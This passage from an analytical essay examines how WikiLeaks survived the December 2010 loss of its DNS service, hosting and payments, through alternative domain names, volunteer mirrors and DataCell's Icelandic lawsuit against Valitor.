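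By about 1 pm Eastern time WikiLeaks was advertising German, Finnish and Dutch names, and the party had published a list of 21 alternative addresses, according to SBS's *Swiss WikiLeaks blocked*. On Saturday Simonet wrote that the party had set up five name servers in Switzerland and that wikileaks.ch would now be available "forever". All five would still have been exposed to the Swiss authorities. By 8 December, Rashid reports, the name had 14 name servers from 11 providers in eight countries, including Canada and Malaysia. A lookup can succeed as long as one of them responds, so no single provider could repeat what EveryDNS had done.

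### Why SWITCH left the name alone

All 14 name servers would have been useless if the Swiss registry had removed wikileaks.ch from its list. SWITCH, a non-profit foundation, ran the .ch registry and also dealt directly with the people who registered names, so it combined the roles that the Public Interest Registry and Dynadot had for wikileaks.org.

SWITCH told the Pirate Party on 4 December that it saw no reason to block the name. A *Guardian* report, reproduced on a blog as *Wikileaks, Bahnhof, Switch* (2010), presented this as a refusal of French and American demands, but the demands it describes were general calls for companies to cut ties with WikiLeaks, and it gives no example of one addressed to SWITCH. *WikiLeaks uses Swiss Web address as options narrow* (Heilprin, 2010) reports that the US ambassador did warn Switzerland that week, but the warning was about sheltering Assange.

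SWITCH gave its reasons for not deleting wikileaks.ch in a statement quoted in Goldstein Report's *Swiss Registry Outlines Why Wikileaks.ch Can't Be Deleted*. It said that it was not responsible for the content of websites, and that whether this site's content broke criminal law was "a matter for the courts to decide on". To delete the name, it would need a court order specifying which laws the site had broken.

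Swiss rules on blocking were consistent with this position. The relevant article, which Dan (2010) quoted on a Swiss network engineers' mailing list a few weeks earlier, required the registry to block a name if there was a well-founded suspicion that someone was using it to obtain sensitive data by unlawful methods or to spread harmful software, and if a recognised body fighting cybercrime requested the block. Without a request, the registry could block such a name for at most five working days. The rule was aimed at fraudulent sites that trick people into giving up passwords and did not mention publishing secrets, though a hostile lawyer might have tried to argue that "unlawful methods" covered a site that invites leaks.

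The law professor Roger Alford thought SWITCH was acting "at its peril". In Opinio Juris' *Are Domain Name Registrars Liable for Wikileaks' Criminal Conduct?* (2010), he argued that registrars lose their legal immunity in the United States and the European Union once they know a customer is breaking the law. He also pointed to SWITCH's contract, which allowed it to revoke a name if the holder broke the law or if SWITCH itself was at evident risk of liability.

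Alford's argument assumed that WikiLeaks had committed a crime, but no one had charged it with one. When readers objected, he said that a registrar would have the necessary notice once Assange was charged, or at the latest convicted, which is much closer to SWITCH's view. Switzerland is also outside the European Union, and the EU rule he quoted concerns companies that store a customer's information, whereas a registry does not store a website's content. The contract was also a doubtful basis for revocation, because the Pirate Party, not WikiLeaks, held wikileaks.ch.

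Like OVH, SWITCH therefore had some discretion and chose not to use it. Leenaars expected that the US government would have needed Swiss cooperation to seize the name. Host-country protection applied here because the name ended in .ch, regardless of where the servers were. The extent of that protection depends on the rules in force at the time. According to Switch's *By order of the Federal Office of Communications*, authorities can now ask the registry to revoke or block a name in administrative proceedings as well as criminal ones.

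### How long a replacement took

About six hours after EveryDNS stopped serving its domain name, WikiLeaks had a public IP address and a substitute name. It lost the substitute later that day but had a more reliable setup by the end of the weekend. On Sunday 5 December, the Pirate Party counted about 3,000 visitors a second at wikileaks.ch.

The original name took much longer to return. The Next Web's *Wikileaks.org domain comes back online, helped by new DNS providers* (2010) reports that it came back at 4:23 am Central European Time on 11 December, almost exactly eight days after the cut-off. Domain Name Wire's *I thought these guys were tech savvy?* argued that WikiLeaks could have logged in to its Dynadot account at any time and entered another DNS operator. The argument is right on the technical side, because Cieslak's trace shows that other networks could keep the old .org entry for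 up to a day. A change made when EveryDNS gave notice would therefore have reached nearly everyone by the time the service ended.

Finding an operator willing to face the attacks was harder than changing an entry, as one of the site's readers replied. WikiLeaks also seems to have been badly organised. EasyDNS dealt with volunteers outside WikiLeaks and noted confusion about who controlled wikileaks.org. When the name returned, it used Dynadot's name servers and sent visitors to a mirror in Russia, according to Netcraft's *WikiLeaks.org back in the USA*. Some people doubted that WikiLeaks controlled the mirror. A familiar name helps visitors judge whether a site is genuine, which a list of 21 substitutes cannot easily do.

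The quick recovery depended on other people. A sympathetic party had registered a second domain name in advance, that name's registry left the question of legality to the courts, and several DNS operators were willing to take the risk. WikiLeaks also relied on Twitter and Google, two more American companies, to tell the public where it had gone. Press coverage around the world helped too. Some of the less famous sites in the survey by Zuckerman and colleagues were still offline weeks after an attack.

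## Mirrors: what copies save and what they do not

In the first days of December, each new hosting or domain name company that WikiLeaks found could also drop it. Mirrors reduced this dependence, because nobody can remove a site by persuading one company when hundreds of servers hold a full copy.

Volunteers began copying the site before WikiLeaks asked them to. On 3 December Boing Boing (2010) judged the copies impossible to catalogue and linked to five separate lists of them. The copies varied in quality. In the mailing-list discussion where Amodio had posted EveryDNS's statement, Ben McGinnes reported trying three addresses for the cables site from one such list. One did not respond, another belonged to Amazon, which would no longer host the site, and the third worked but was out of date, with 294 cables.

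### The call for server space

On Saturday 4 December, a WikiLeaks call for volunteers to offer space on their web servers was circulating. The aim was to make it "impossible to ever fully remove Wikileaks from the Internet", according to the text reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Mass-mirroring Wikileaks*.

Slashdot's *WikiLeaks Starts Mass Mirroring Effort* (2010) describes the method. A volunteer gave WikiLeaks an account on the server and installed a public key that WikiLeaks had posted, which allowed the holder of the matching private key to log in. WikiLeaks then logged in and copied its files into an agreed folder, so it could add new cables to the mirrors without the volunteers having to do anything.

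Copying the WikiLeaks site was practical because it was static: its pages were finished files that a server only had to send out. Many websites assemble each page from a database when a visitor requests it, so copying them also requires reproducing the software and the database. The complete WikiLeaks site took up only a few gigabytes.

One Slashdot reader pointed out that volunteers were letting a stranger log in to their machines, and that the key came from an unencrypted page and so could have been anyone's. Others suggested limiting the account to the copying program, or giving WikiLeaks a virtual machine that did nothing else. The Next Web reported that WikiLeaks made volunteers tick a box saying they knew that hosting a copy "may be dangerous".

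WikiLeaks promised to publish its list of mirrors once it had 50. ITPro's *Wikileaks attempts "mass mirror"* says it had 208 within hours, but Somaiya (2010), in *Hundreds of WikiLeaks Mirror Sites Appear*, gives the same figure for late on Sunday, so about a day is more likely. WikiLeaks then kept a running total, which the Assam Times and a reader commenting on Techdirt's *The More Some Try To Kill Wikileaks, The More It Spreads* (2010) both copied with its time stamp. Wikipedia's *WikiLeaks* (2010) recorded a later total. Muller (2010), in *Visualizing Wikileaks mirrors*, used a small program to collect the addresses on the list and map them.

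| Date (December 2010) | Mirrors listed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5th, late | at least 208 | Somaiya |
| 6th, 00:25 GMT | 355 | Assam Times |
| 6th, later in the day | over 500 | Techdirt |
| 6th, 22:32 GMT | 729 | Reader's comment on Techdirt |
| 9th | about 1,334 | Muller |
| 10th | 1,885 | Wikipedia |
| 14th | 1,885 | iTnews |

The number of mirrors on WikiLeaks' list grew by hundreds a day, then stayed the same for four days. Either the rush had ended or WikiLeaks had stopped updating the list. Figures of more than 2,000 for the middle of the month must date from after the 14th or include unlisted copies. *WikiLeaks' Assange* (Mayer and Koltermann, 2010) reports that Assange himself spoke of 2,000 sites at the end of December.

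These numbers count addresses, and one server can have several. Muller's map showed many of the mirrors in Europe, some of them apparently in the same data centre. The Australian Pirate Party contributed two mirrors, both on a Swedish company's servers, according to iTnews' *Pirate Party launches Australian Wikileaks mirrors*. So fewer than 1,885 companies would have had to act to remove everything, though still far too many to approach one at a time. The list also changed constantly as sites opened and closed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks mirror sites*.

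Each mirror still depended on a host, and the host could be as nervous as Amazon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) heard from a man who had mirrored the cables and whose provider, SiteGround, had suspended his account after a complaint from its own provider, SoftLayer. SoftLayer would not discuss the matter with him because he was not its customer. SiteGround eventually explained that SoftLayer feared a DDoS attack, which had not happened but might break SiteGround's terms of use if it did. The suspension would have taken a publisher with only one website offline, but readers of the cables would not have noticed it because hundreds of other copies were available.

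### One name for many copies

Visitors still had to find a working mirror, and a list on wikileaks.ch was no help if that domain name failed. Some volunteers therefore set up DNS mirrors. A DNS mirror is a domain name that points to the numerical addresses of many full copies of the site instead of the usual single address, and it stores no documents itself. Visitors can reach the site if any one of those addresses works. Stéphane Bortzmeyer, the French registry engineer who had found working addresses on the night of the EveryDNS cut-off, ran a DNS mirror with 157 addresses.

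On a server shared by several sites, a request under an unfamiliar name brings up a default site, which may have nothing to do with WikiLeaks, so Bortzmeyer had to check each mirror before entering its address. *Testing Wikileaks DNS mirrors* (Bortzmeyer, 2010) offered a program that fetched a page from each address, checked that it looked like WikiLeaks and counted the cables. In his example, two addresses had 1,269 cables and a third returned the wrong page. He wrote that some other mirrors were a long way behind.

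The length of the list also caused trouble. The DNS originally allowed answers of up to 512 bytes, and Bortzmeyer's list needed 2,753. Engineers had lifted the limit ten years earlier, and standard software handled longer answers well, but many older or badly configured devices did not. Bortzmeyer (2010), in *WikiLeaks DNS mirrors and the limits of the DNS*, explains that the name server then sends a shortened answer marked as incomplete, and the user's side is supposed to ask again over a different kind of connection that can carry the rest. The name servers of Free, the second-largest French internet provider, handled long answers in the newer format but refused this second request. A home router that a colleague tested also refused it, and passed on only 23 entries.

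A longer list was harder to disable, but some of the people it was meant for could not use it. Bortzmeyer also kept a shorter list under another name. Both names ended in .fr, so the French registry could in principle have removed them. The protection came from several people in different countries doing the same thing.

### Copies that WikiLeaks did not control

Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and online crime, said in *Wikileaks Mirror Malware Warning* (2010) that the company hosting the Russian mirror behind the restored wikileaks.org worked mainly for criminals. More than 40 criminal sites shared the mirror's IP address, including imitations of PayPal and a German bank. The mirror was not on WikiLeaks' official list. Spamhaus warned that the mirror's files might contain malicious software, but did not report finding any.

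The mirror's operator answered that the site was clean and that its neighbours were "none of our business". The operator also said they had chosen a "bulletproof" host because Amazon and other big companies had dropped WikiLeaks. A member of an internet-governance mailing list quoted the reply under the heading *Wikileaks.org*. The explanation is reasonable, but a host that ignores letters from governments and large companies suits fraudsters as well as controversial publishers.

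The reply carried the WikiLeaks logo, which was as easy to copy as the cables, and many readers took it for a statement by WikiLeaks. Some wrote to Spamhaus accusing it of working for the US government. They could have checked the official list, but evidently did not.

Copying also meant that WikiLeaks could not take anything back. In the summer of 2010 it gave David Leigh, a *Guardian* journalist, a password to an encrypted file containing all the cables. Christian Grothoff, a computer scientist who testified at Assange's extradition hearing in 2020, said the file later turned up on some mirrors, most likely by accident. As far as he could tell, it was not on the mirrors that WikiLeaks had encouraged people to set up. Packet Storm's *WikiLeaks Accidentally Leaks Full Cache Of Cables* describes another route, in which staff who left WikiLeaks took the file and returned it in December, and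 supporters then released an archive of the returned material.

In February 2011 Leigh and a colleague printed the password in a book. Grothoff told the court that WikiLeaks had no way to change it on copies that other people held, according to Computer Weekly's *WikiLeaks published unredacted cables after password was disclosed in book*. A German weekly reported in August that it had found the file and opened it with a password from the internet. Within about a week other sites had published the decrypted cables, and WikiLeaks followed on 2 September. The cables named informants in Iran, China and Afghanistan, according to *Leak at WikiLeaks* (Stöcker, 2011). Prosecutors called Grothoff biased because he had signed a letter supporting Assange. Any bias might matter to who published first, but it hardly affects his point that WikiLeaks couldn't change the password on other people's copies.

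### The organisation behind the files

A mirror could not do the work that had produced its pages. It could not receive documents from sources, and the people running it could not redact or release the unpublished cables. It did not collect donations, which WikiLeaks needed after the payment companies stopped serving it. It also could not replace the staff who had resigned that autumn, before any of the companies acted.

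A Techdirt reader was right on 6 December that mirrors "are only able to mirror what has allready become available", but premature in concluding that WikiLeaks was therefore as good as dead. WikiLeaks and its partner newspapers were still publishing, and the mirrors distributed what they released. The working copies that Bortzmeyer tested on 10 December had 1,269 cables, and the total kept rising.

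In July 2010 WikiLeaks posted a 1.4-gigabyte encrypted file labelled "insurance", which was widely copied. Benkler reads this as a threat to release damaging material if anyone arrested or killed Assange. Assange denied this in his notes on Benkler's draft. He wrote that WikiLeaks would give out the passwords to its backups if it could no longer publish, so that others could take over the work and there would be no point in arresting or killing its members. On either account, people with copies could not read them until someone who had the password chose to release it. The password stayed secret after British police arrested Assange on 7 December.

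### Was the attack on WikiLeaks ineffective?

Benkler calls the whole response to WikiLeaks, by both officials and companies, "dramatic, extensive, overwrought, and ineffective". He considers four aims it might have had and thinks it failed at all of them: stopping access to the cables, casting doubt on them, drawing attention away from them, and preventing others from publishing leaks outside the established press.

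He is clearly right about access for the general public. By 8 December, *WikiLeaks avoids shutdown as supporters worldwide go on the offensive* (Warrick and Pegoraro, 2010) described WikiLeaks as "stronger than ever", at least in its ability to publish online. How much the mirrors contributed to this is less clear, because the main site was already back under other names when the official campaign began, and five newspapers had held the entire collection since before the first company withdrew. The mirrors probably mattered most as a reserve, because they made it pointless to keep attacking the main site.

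Some readers did lose access. US government agencies forbade employees to read the cables at work or blocked the site on office computers, and the Library of Congress blocked it for visitors. More copies could not help these people, because the restrictions applied to the readers.

Nobody seriously argued that the cables were fakes. Benkler's evidence on attention is more mixed than his verdict. He tracked certain words in 25 leading American news outlets and found that the sexual assault allegations against Assange in Sweden competed with the contents of the documents for space, though he thought the distraction was only partial. The companies that withdrew did not cause that distraction.

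Benkler's four aims do not include the survival of WikiLeaks as an organisation, and on that measure "ineffective" is too strong. WikiLeaks continued to operate and publish, but Benkler writes that having to use less efficient ways of receiving money "inflicted real damage". Anyone who wanted to weaken the organisation and did not mind that the cables were public had some success.

For later publishers, Benkler points to the new leak sites that appeared within weeks. Former WikiLeaks members announced OpenLeaks, and a separate group started Brussels Leaks to cover the European Union's institutions. WL Central's *Updated New Whistleblowing Sites and Games* (2010) also lists BalkanLeaks, which a Bulgarian living in Paris had set up. In January 2011 the broadcaster Al Jazeera opened its own system for receiving leaks, starting with a large collection of Palestinian documents. Benkler compares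 this to music sharing, where closing Napster only encouraged people to build successors that were harder to sue.

The new sites show that the companies' actions did not frighten everyone off. They are weaker evidence that an independent publisher could survive the same treatment. Benkler wrote only a few months later, when OpenLeaks was still mostly a plan. Al Jazeera, his strongest example, was an established broadcaster with its own audience, and OpenLeaks and Brussels Leaks meant to publish through established media and campaign groups. That was a sensible response to what happened to WikiLeaks, but it also suggests that the founders did not want to stand alone as WikiLeaks had. A list of new sites also cannot include people who considered starting one and decided against it.

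### Without a famous cause

The mirrors had an obvious advantage that other publishers could not count on. On 6 December Berjon (2010) argued on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, that they existed "only because this is a high profile case with a large sympathetic community". A smaller cause facing the same methods would probably be offline already, he thought, or at least in much worse trouble. He added that static pages can be copied with a single command, while a service with a complicated setup or a changing database is far harder to reproduce. (Stored model weights and a running AI model differ in a similar way.)

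The way the mirrors spread supports him. A report in the Taipei Times (2010) compares it to the Streisand effect, named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to have a photograph of her house removed from the internet prompted hundreds of people to copy it. The effect depends on an audience that hears about the attempt and cares. WikiLeaks was on front pages around the world and had organised allies. The news site IVN reported that Pirate Parties in several countries had passed a joint resolution to mirror the site. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online education, thought WikiLeaks would survive, but that people who depended on a few large providers could be made to disappear "for increasingly trivial offences".

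Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, replied to Berjon in *wikileaks* (2010) with an idea he called "Mutual Aid". He suggested that people who link to a page might sometimes keep a copy of it, and that those linking to less popular pages should do so more often, so that everything would have a copy somewhere. He partly agreed with Berjon's other point, saying that someone could copy a database service if it used standard formats, but that this would not happen automatically.

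Berjon is right that a less popular publisher could not have expected hundreds of volunteers in a weekend. But it could have kept its files available without them, because one up-to-date copy is enough if readers can find it. A publisher with a few gigabytes of static pages could ask friends in three or four countries to keep a copy each. A determined opponent could still get four copies taken down one at a time. Each might have a host like SiteGround, which gave up a mirror over an attack that had not happened, and a small publisher's readers would have no *New York Times* report from which to learn where the remaining copies were.

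Such a publisher would also have to make its arrangements early and maintain them, because volunteers lose interest. Mattias Geniar, a hosting engineer, tracked the WikiLeaks mirrors partly to see whether any were on his company's network, where they might attract attacks. He stopped in April 2011 because "the major rush on these mirrors is now over" (Geniar 2011, *WikiLeaks Mirror Hosting Page now offline*).

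## Payments: the blockade and the Icelandic court case

WikiLeaks found new hosts within hours and a dependable domain name within days, but ordinary card donations took almost two and a half years to return. Volunteers had helped by mirroring the site, but they could not restore card payments, because these have to pass through companies that follow the rules of Visa, Mastercard or one of their few competitors.

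### The route of a card donation

Suppose a supporter in Berlin gave WikiLeaks 25 euros by card in November 2010. The supporter typed the card number into a web page belonging to DataCell, an Icelandic hosting company that collected donations for WikiLeaks. DataCell's payment gateway, the software that handles card details, passed the request to an acquirer, a company licensed by a card network to accept card payments for merchants. The acquirer sent the request through the network to the issuing bank, which had given the supporter the card. If the bank approved, the money went through the network to the acquirer, then to DataCell, and then to Sunshine Press, WikiLeaks' corporate arm.

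| Company | In this case | How it could stop the donation | Who would be unable to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing bank | The donor's bank | Refuse payments to WikiLeaks | That bank's customers |
| Card network | Visa or Mastercard | Forbid acquirers to serve the recipient | Everyone with that brand of card |
| Acquirer | Teller and Korta, later Valitor | Close the recipient's account | All card donors, until another acquirer steps in |
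| Collector | DataCell | Stop passing the money on | All card donors, until another collector steps in |

A merchant who loses an acquirer can normally go to another, but every acquirer needs the card networks' permission, so changing acquirers would not get around a block by the networks. Computerwoche's *MasterCard, Visa face EU complaint over WikiLeaks donations* reports that DataCell later cited European card market shares of 67.6 percent for Visa and 27.7 percent for Mastercard, which left less than 5 percent for everyone else.

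DataCell had signed contracts with two acquirers, Teller of Denmark and Korta, on 18 October 2010, and had made clear that it wanted to collect payments for WikiLeaks. Both acquirers ended the service on 7 December, according to emptywheel's *The WikiLeaks Suit Against Visa and MasterCard* (2011), which quotes DataCell's draft complaint. DataCell shared no owners or managers with WikiLeaks, but it also lost card payments for its other customers. Teller said that Visa and Mastercard would not let any European acquirer take DataCell on, even if it stopped working for WikiLeaks.

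According to the complaint, as summarised in iTnews' *DataCell files complaint on payment shutdown*, Visa Europe had ordered Teller to cut DataCell off and investigate, citing the need to protect its brand. Teller found no sign that Sunshine Press had broken Visa's rules or Icelandic law, but it found that DataCell had broken Visa's rules by collecting payments on Sunshine Press's behalf. The objection to DataCell concerned its permission to collect for someone else, not the cables. Even after clearing WikiLeaks, Teller could not serve it until Visa Europe agreed.

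### PayPal and the State Department letter

PayPal, which moves money between its own account holders, had acted three days before the acquirers. On 4 December it closed the account of the Wau Holland Foundation, a small German charity that had been collecting donations for WikiLeaks since 2009. According to The Local's *WikiLeaks sponsor in trouble with the taxman* (2010), PayPal told the foundation that its "financial support to WikiLeaks" had violated the acceptable use policy. The foundation replied that passing on such donations was lawful in Germany.

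Osama Bedier, a PayPal vice president, gave a fuller explanation at a technology conference in Paris on 8 December. He said PayPal had acted because of a State Department letter, DW reported. He also said the job of the people who enforced PayPal's policy included making sure "that we comply with regulations around the world, and that we protect our brand". Some of the audience took this to mean PayPal had complied with a government request.

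Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, had sent the letter to WikiLeaks, not PayPal, on 27 November, the day before the first cables appeared, and Reuters had published it. Koh asked nothing of PayPal. He wrote that if anyone had provided the material without authorisation, they had provided it "in violation of U.S. law", and that the violation would continue for as long as WikiLeaks held it. This is narrower than DW's summary, which says that Koh called the publication of the cables a violation of US law. His letter gave a government lawyer's opinion, untested in court, about documents that WikiLeaks had not yet published. The difference between leaking and publishing matters a great deal in American law because, as *Internet Privatization, WikiLeaks, and Free Expression* (Daly, 2014) explains, the First Amendment can protect a publisher even when the person who supplied the documents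 committed a crime.

The letter also doesn't explain why PayPal closed a German charity's account, as the journalist Markus Beckedahl pointed out (Beckedahl, in *Paypal erklärt sich (irgendwie)*). PayPal seems to have read a public letter to someone else and decided that the risk was too great. Two years later, Assange was still saying that PayPal had received the letter from the authorities. His version suggests that PayPal was obeying them, which the evidence does not establish. Benkler counts Koh's phrasing among the official acts that helped trigger the withdrawals, which is a fair description.

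PayPal promised to release the money left in the account to the foundation, according to a company statement that a reader posted under Beckedahl's article.

### What the card companies and banks said

The Swiss postal bank closed Assange's personal account on 6 December, saying he had given false information in his application. This was the only stated reason unrelated to the cables. The timing looks suspicious, but a court can at least check whether the information was false.

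Mastercard said WikiLeaks was engaged in illegal activity. Visa and Bank of America said it had violated their terms, according to Daly. Daly notes that no court or other legal authority had found WikiLeaks' conduct illegal.

The card networks had to explain themselves in more detail when DataCell complained to the European Commission. WikiLeaks published some of the documents in November 2012, and *Documents Show Lieberman, King Behind Financial Blockade of WikiLeaks* (Tennant, 2012) quotes them. The article, published in the conservative magazine *The New American*, interprets the filings more confidently than they allow, but its quotations are useful. Mastercard now relied less on illegality than before. It told the Commission that a link with an organisation harming national interests, and possibly endangering lives, would be "damaging for the public perception of MasterCard".

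Visa cited a policy against using its system for anything illegal in the merchant's country or the cardholder's. Host-country protection does little for a merchant under such a rule, because the merchant's activity must also be legal in every customer's country. WikiLeaks could have complied with Icelandic law and still have broken the rule if its activity was illegal in the United States, where some of its donors lived.

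Even so, the policy is a poor explanation for what Visa did. Nobody had charged WikiLeaks with a crime in the United States, and the US Treasury later refused to put it on a sanctions list, saying there were no grounds to do so. Even if donations from Americans had been illegal, Visa could have refused American cards and still let a German donor pay an Icelandic company, but it stopped both. Only about 35 percent of the money that WikiLeaks received through PayPal in 2010 came from the United States.

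The filings also reopened the question of whether officials had influenced the blockade. Mastercard denied any contact with public authorities before its decision, but acknowledged conversations with staff of Senator Lieberman and of Peter King, who chaired the House homeland security committee. It also said it had talked to the FBI, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security about possible cyberattacks. Lieberman's spokeswoman replied that neither he nor his staff had contacted Mastercard or Visa in any way.

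One of these accounts must be wrong about whether the conversations happened. It is hard to see why Mastercard would invent them, since they made its decision look less independent. But if its account is accurate, they took place after it had already withdrawn, so they cannot have caused the withdrawal. They might have discouraged it from changing its mind. (Whether official contact of this kind can be unlawful is a matter for the American court tests on coercion.)

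### Counting the loss

In October 2011 WikiLeaks suspended publishing to focus on raising money, saying the blockade had "destroyed 95% of our revenue". Assange has also put the lost share at 80 to 90 percent. Estimates of the total loss grew over time. Finextra reports a WikiLeaks claim of more than $20 million, and Assange told journalists in November 2012 that it was "at least $50 million", according to American Banker's *WikiLeaks Lost $50 Million Over Payment Block, Assange Says*.

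The Wau Holland Foundation's accounts for 2010 are the best independent check. The foundation received 1.3 million euros (about $1.9 million) for WikiLeaks that year. According to Deseret News' *German foundation paid WikiLeaks $585,000 in 2010*, about 500,000 euros of this arrived in December. Donors gave 103,000 euros through PayPal in the four days before PayPal closed the account, and 400,000 euros by bank transfer over the month.

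These accounts confirm that PayPal was valuable, bringing in nearly 26,000 euros a day at the height of the publicity, but they also show that large sums could still arrive without it. They are not enough to confirm a 95 percent fall, because they stop at the end of 2010 and exclude card donations made through DataCell.

The size of any fall in donations also depends on the baseline. Donations rose when WikiLeaks was in the news. According to Assange Watch (2011), April 2010, when WikiLeaks released the helicopter video, was another big month for donations. Some decline after December was therefore likely even if every company had kept serving WikiLeaks. If the foundation's receipts had dropped 95 percent from their December level, they would have been about 25,000 euros a month, which is 77 percent below the monthly average for 2010. Both percentages would be accurate, and a campaigner would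 probably quote the larger one.

The $50 million claim is much harder to believe. It is about 26 times what the foundation received in all of 2010, and the blockade had lasted less than two years. Assange also said that WikiLeaks had once received 120,000 euros a day in Europe, according to Computerworld's *Credit card blockade WikiLeaks donations likely legal, EU says*. DataCell may have collected that much on an exceptional day, but WikiLeaks would have had to stay near the top of the news for most of the two years to lose $50 million.

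The blockade hurt WikiLeaks surprisingly quickly. The foundation paid out only about 402,000 euros for WikiLeaks in 2010, and WL Central's *Wau Holland Foundation submits annual report on Wikileaks donations* (2011) adds that PayPal took 30,000 in fees. If PayPal released the rest as promised, roughly 870,000 euros remained, enough for two more years at the same rate. Yet WikiLeaks stopped publishing ten months into the blockade. Its costs had probably risen, and it may have had expenses that the foundation did not cover. The suspension was also a good way to draw donors' attention to the blockade.

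The blockade still did damage. Assange said that the staff had taken a 40 percent pay cut and that WikiLeaks was publishing less. Losing donations would have that effect because, according to the accounts, only about 60,000 euros of the 2010 spending went on hardware. Most of the rest paid for reviewing and editing documents, producing video, travel and allowances for the people who ran the projects.

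WikiLeaks also had trouble paying other people. Assange complained in 2012 that it could not pay its lawyers in South America directly because Bank of America blocked the transfers. Banks could also block payments from an organisation that takes no donations, such as a company renting computers to run an AI model.

### A gateway that opened for a day

DataCell tried again in June 2011, signing a contract with Valitor, an Icelandic acquirer formerly called Visa Iceland. Valitor tested, certified and opened the new gateway. On 7 July DataCell announced that people could again donate by Visa and Mastercard, and for the first time by American Express. According to Softpedia (2011), DataCell took this as a sign that the card companies wanted to avoid a legal complaint.

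Visa noticed the gateway in less than a day, and Valitor closed it on 8 July without warning. *Wikileaks collectors' request denied* (Daðason, 2015) reports that the few hours' worth of donations went into an escrow account and reached WikiLeaks only much later. DataCell's chief executive, Andreas Fink, said that Visa had given the order and that Mastercard and American Express payments had stopped automatically with it. Using one acquirer for several card brands is convenient for a merchant, but in this case it meant that one network's objection stopped all three.

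The Icelandic lawsuit was about this closure, not the withdrawals of December 2010. That helped DataCell, because it had a signed contract with a local company that had started to provide the service and then stopped. DataCell did not have to prove that WikiLeaks had a right to receive donations, or that Visa had abused its power.

In July 2012 a district court found that Valitor had broken the contract. It gave the company 14 days to reopen the gateway and set a fine of 800,000 kronur for each day of delay after that. Valitor appealed, and WikiLeaks waited another nine months.

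Iceland's Supreme Court upheld the decision on 24 April 2013. Valitor had refused to process payments for DataCell because DataCell had agreed to collect money for WikiLeaks. The court held that this refusal "shall be considered baseless", as quoted in American Banker's *Iceland's Top Court Orders Valitor to Process WikiLeaks Payments*. Valitor had 15 days to comply or face the same daily penalty of 800,000 kronur, about $6,800.

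Assange called the judgment "a victory for free speech" in a press release (WikiLeaks (2013)). The ruling did help a publisher, but the same press release describes it as a ruling about an unlawfully terminated contract, and any business with the same contract could presumably have won the same order. The laws meant to make Iceland a haven for publishers did not decide the case, and DataCell would have had no contract to enforce if Valitor had turned it away at the start.

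DataCell would then have had few alternatives to Valitor in Iceland. Twelve days before the judgment, the country's competition regulator had fined Valitor in an unrelated case for abusing a dominant position against rival acquirers (Icelandic Competition Authority's *The Competition Authority imposes a 500 million króna fine on Valitor* (2013)).

Valitor complied just before the deadline. On 8 May DataCell's lawyer, Sveinn Andri Sveinsson, said processing could begin that day. He added that Visa Europe had promised in writing not to stop the payments to WikiLeaks, according to American Banker's *WikiLeaks Sees Credit Card Donations Return After Court Ruling*.

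That promise was important because the court's order bound only Valitor. If Visa Europe had told Valitor to keep the gateway shut, Valitor would have had to either pay a penalty of 292 million kronur a year or risk losing the network that much of its business depended on. It might well have paid the penalty. Because Visa Europe gave way, the case never tested whether an Icelandic court could protect a customer against a foreign card network.

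### Six years more for the money

The order restored the service but did not compensate anyone for the 22 months without it. DataCell and Sunshine Press hired Sigurjón Árnason, a former chief executive of the Icelandic bank Landsbankinn, to calculate their loss. He estimated it at 1 to 8 billion kronur, a wide range that mostly reflects how hard it is to estimate donations that were never made. According to Vísir's *Bankruptcy claims upsets operations at Valitor* (2015), the companies sued for 8.1 billion, or 10.3 billion with interest.

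They also asked a court to declare Valitor bankrupt for not paying. This was aggressive, since no court had yet decided that Valitor owed them anything, and the Reykjanes District Court rejected the request in February 2015. Valitor replied that companies whose annual accounts had shown no income for years could hardly have lost billions. Kristinn Hrafnsson, WikiLeaks' spokesman, answered that the accounts showed no income because the donations from July 2011 had not arrived until later. This accounts for only a few hours of donations. But Valitor's argument was also weak, because Valitor itself had cut off the donations that would have been the companies' income.

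On 24 April 2019, exactly six years after the Supreme Court's judgment, the Reykjavík District Court ordered Valitor to pay DataCell and Sunshine Press 1.2 billion kronur. Valitor's owner, Arion Bank, told investors the same day (*Based on the conclusion of the District Court in a case against*, 2019). The award was worth about $10 million, roughly 15 percent of the main claim. It was still about five times the $1.9 million that the Wau Holland Foundation had received in 2010, so the court evidently accepted that the closure had done serious harm.

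A press report preserved in News Sniffer's *Iceland court orders Visa & Mastercard partner Valitor to pay $10mn* says that Valitor had ignored the 2013 order and was being punished for it. But DataCell's own lawyer contradicted this, saying that processing was resuming in May 2013. The damages are much more likely to be for the period before the order.

The same report says that Valitor planned to appeal. Any appeal seems to have changed little. Its owner's 2019 annual report refers to the damages as "paid" (Arion Bank's *Valitor*), and the owner's results for that year include the full 1.2 billion kronur (Arion Bank's *Financial results*). Landsbankinn, which sold its stake in Valitor in 2014, had agreed to bear part of the cost.

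Through the courts, DataCell and WikiLeaks got a working payment gateway after 22 months and money after nearly eight years. An Icelandic acquirer had to provide both. The judgments did not require Visa or Mastercard to pay anything, although by DataCell's account Visa had ordered the cutoff.

### The complaint against the networks

On 14 July 2011, six days after Valitor closed the gateway, DataCell filed a competition complaint with the European Commission against the card networks themselves, Visa and Mastercard (European Sources Online's *Brussels urged to act on WikiLeaks cash curb* (2011)). It argued that they had either acted together as a cartel or abused a dominant position, and that protecting a brand did not justify shutting out a company that collected payments for others.

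The Commission told DataCell in October 2012 that it did not intend to investigate. According to Daly, it left open whether the networks were dominant because it saw no harm to competition either way. It reasoned that DataCell could still serve customers other than WikiLeaks, and that even if DataCell went out of business, many other companies offered similar services in a "global and fragmented" market. The Commission also thought that the networks probably had a legitimate reason for acting, which was to "eliminate the risk of criminal liability or harm to the schemes' brands".

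DataCell disputed the Commission's account. Fink said every card processor DataCell had approached had rejected it because of WikiLeaks, and Teller's 2011 explanation supports him, at least for that year. The Commission may have been describing what DataCell could do if it dropped WikiLeaks, or the networks may have softened their position in the meantime.

Fink's other objection was that the Commission had missed the point. Visa gained no business by cutting off WikiLeaks, so a regulator looking for an unfair commercial advantage would not find one. This is a sound criticism of competition law as a remedy, but not of how the Commission read that law. Competition law protects customers by keeping markets competitive, so it does little for a single unpopular customer when the market works well for everyone else.

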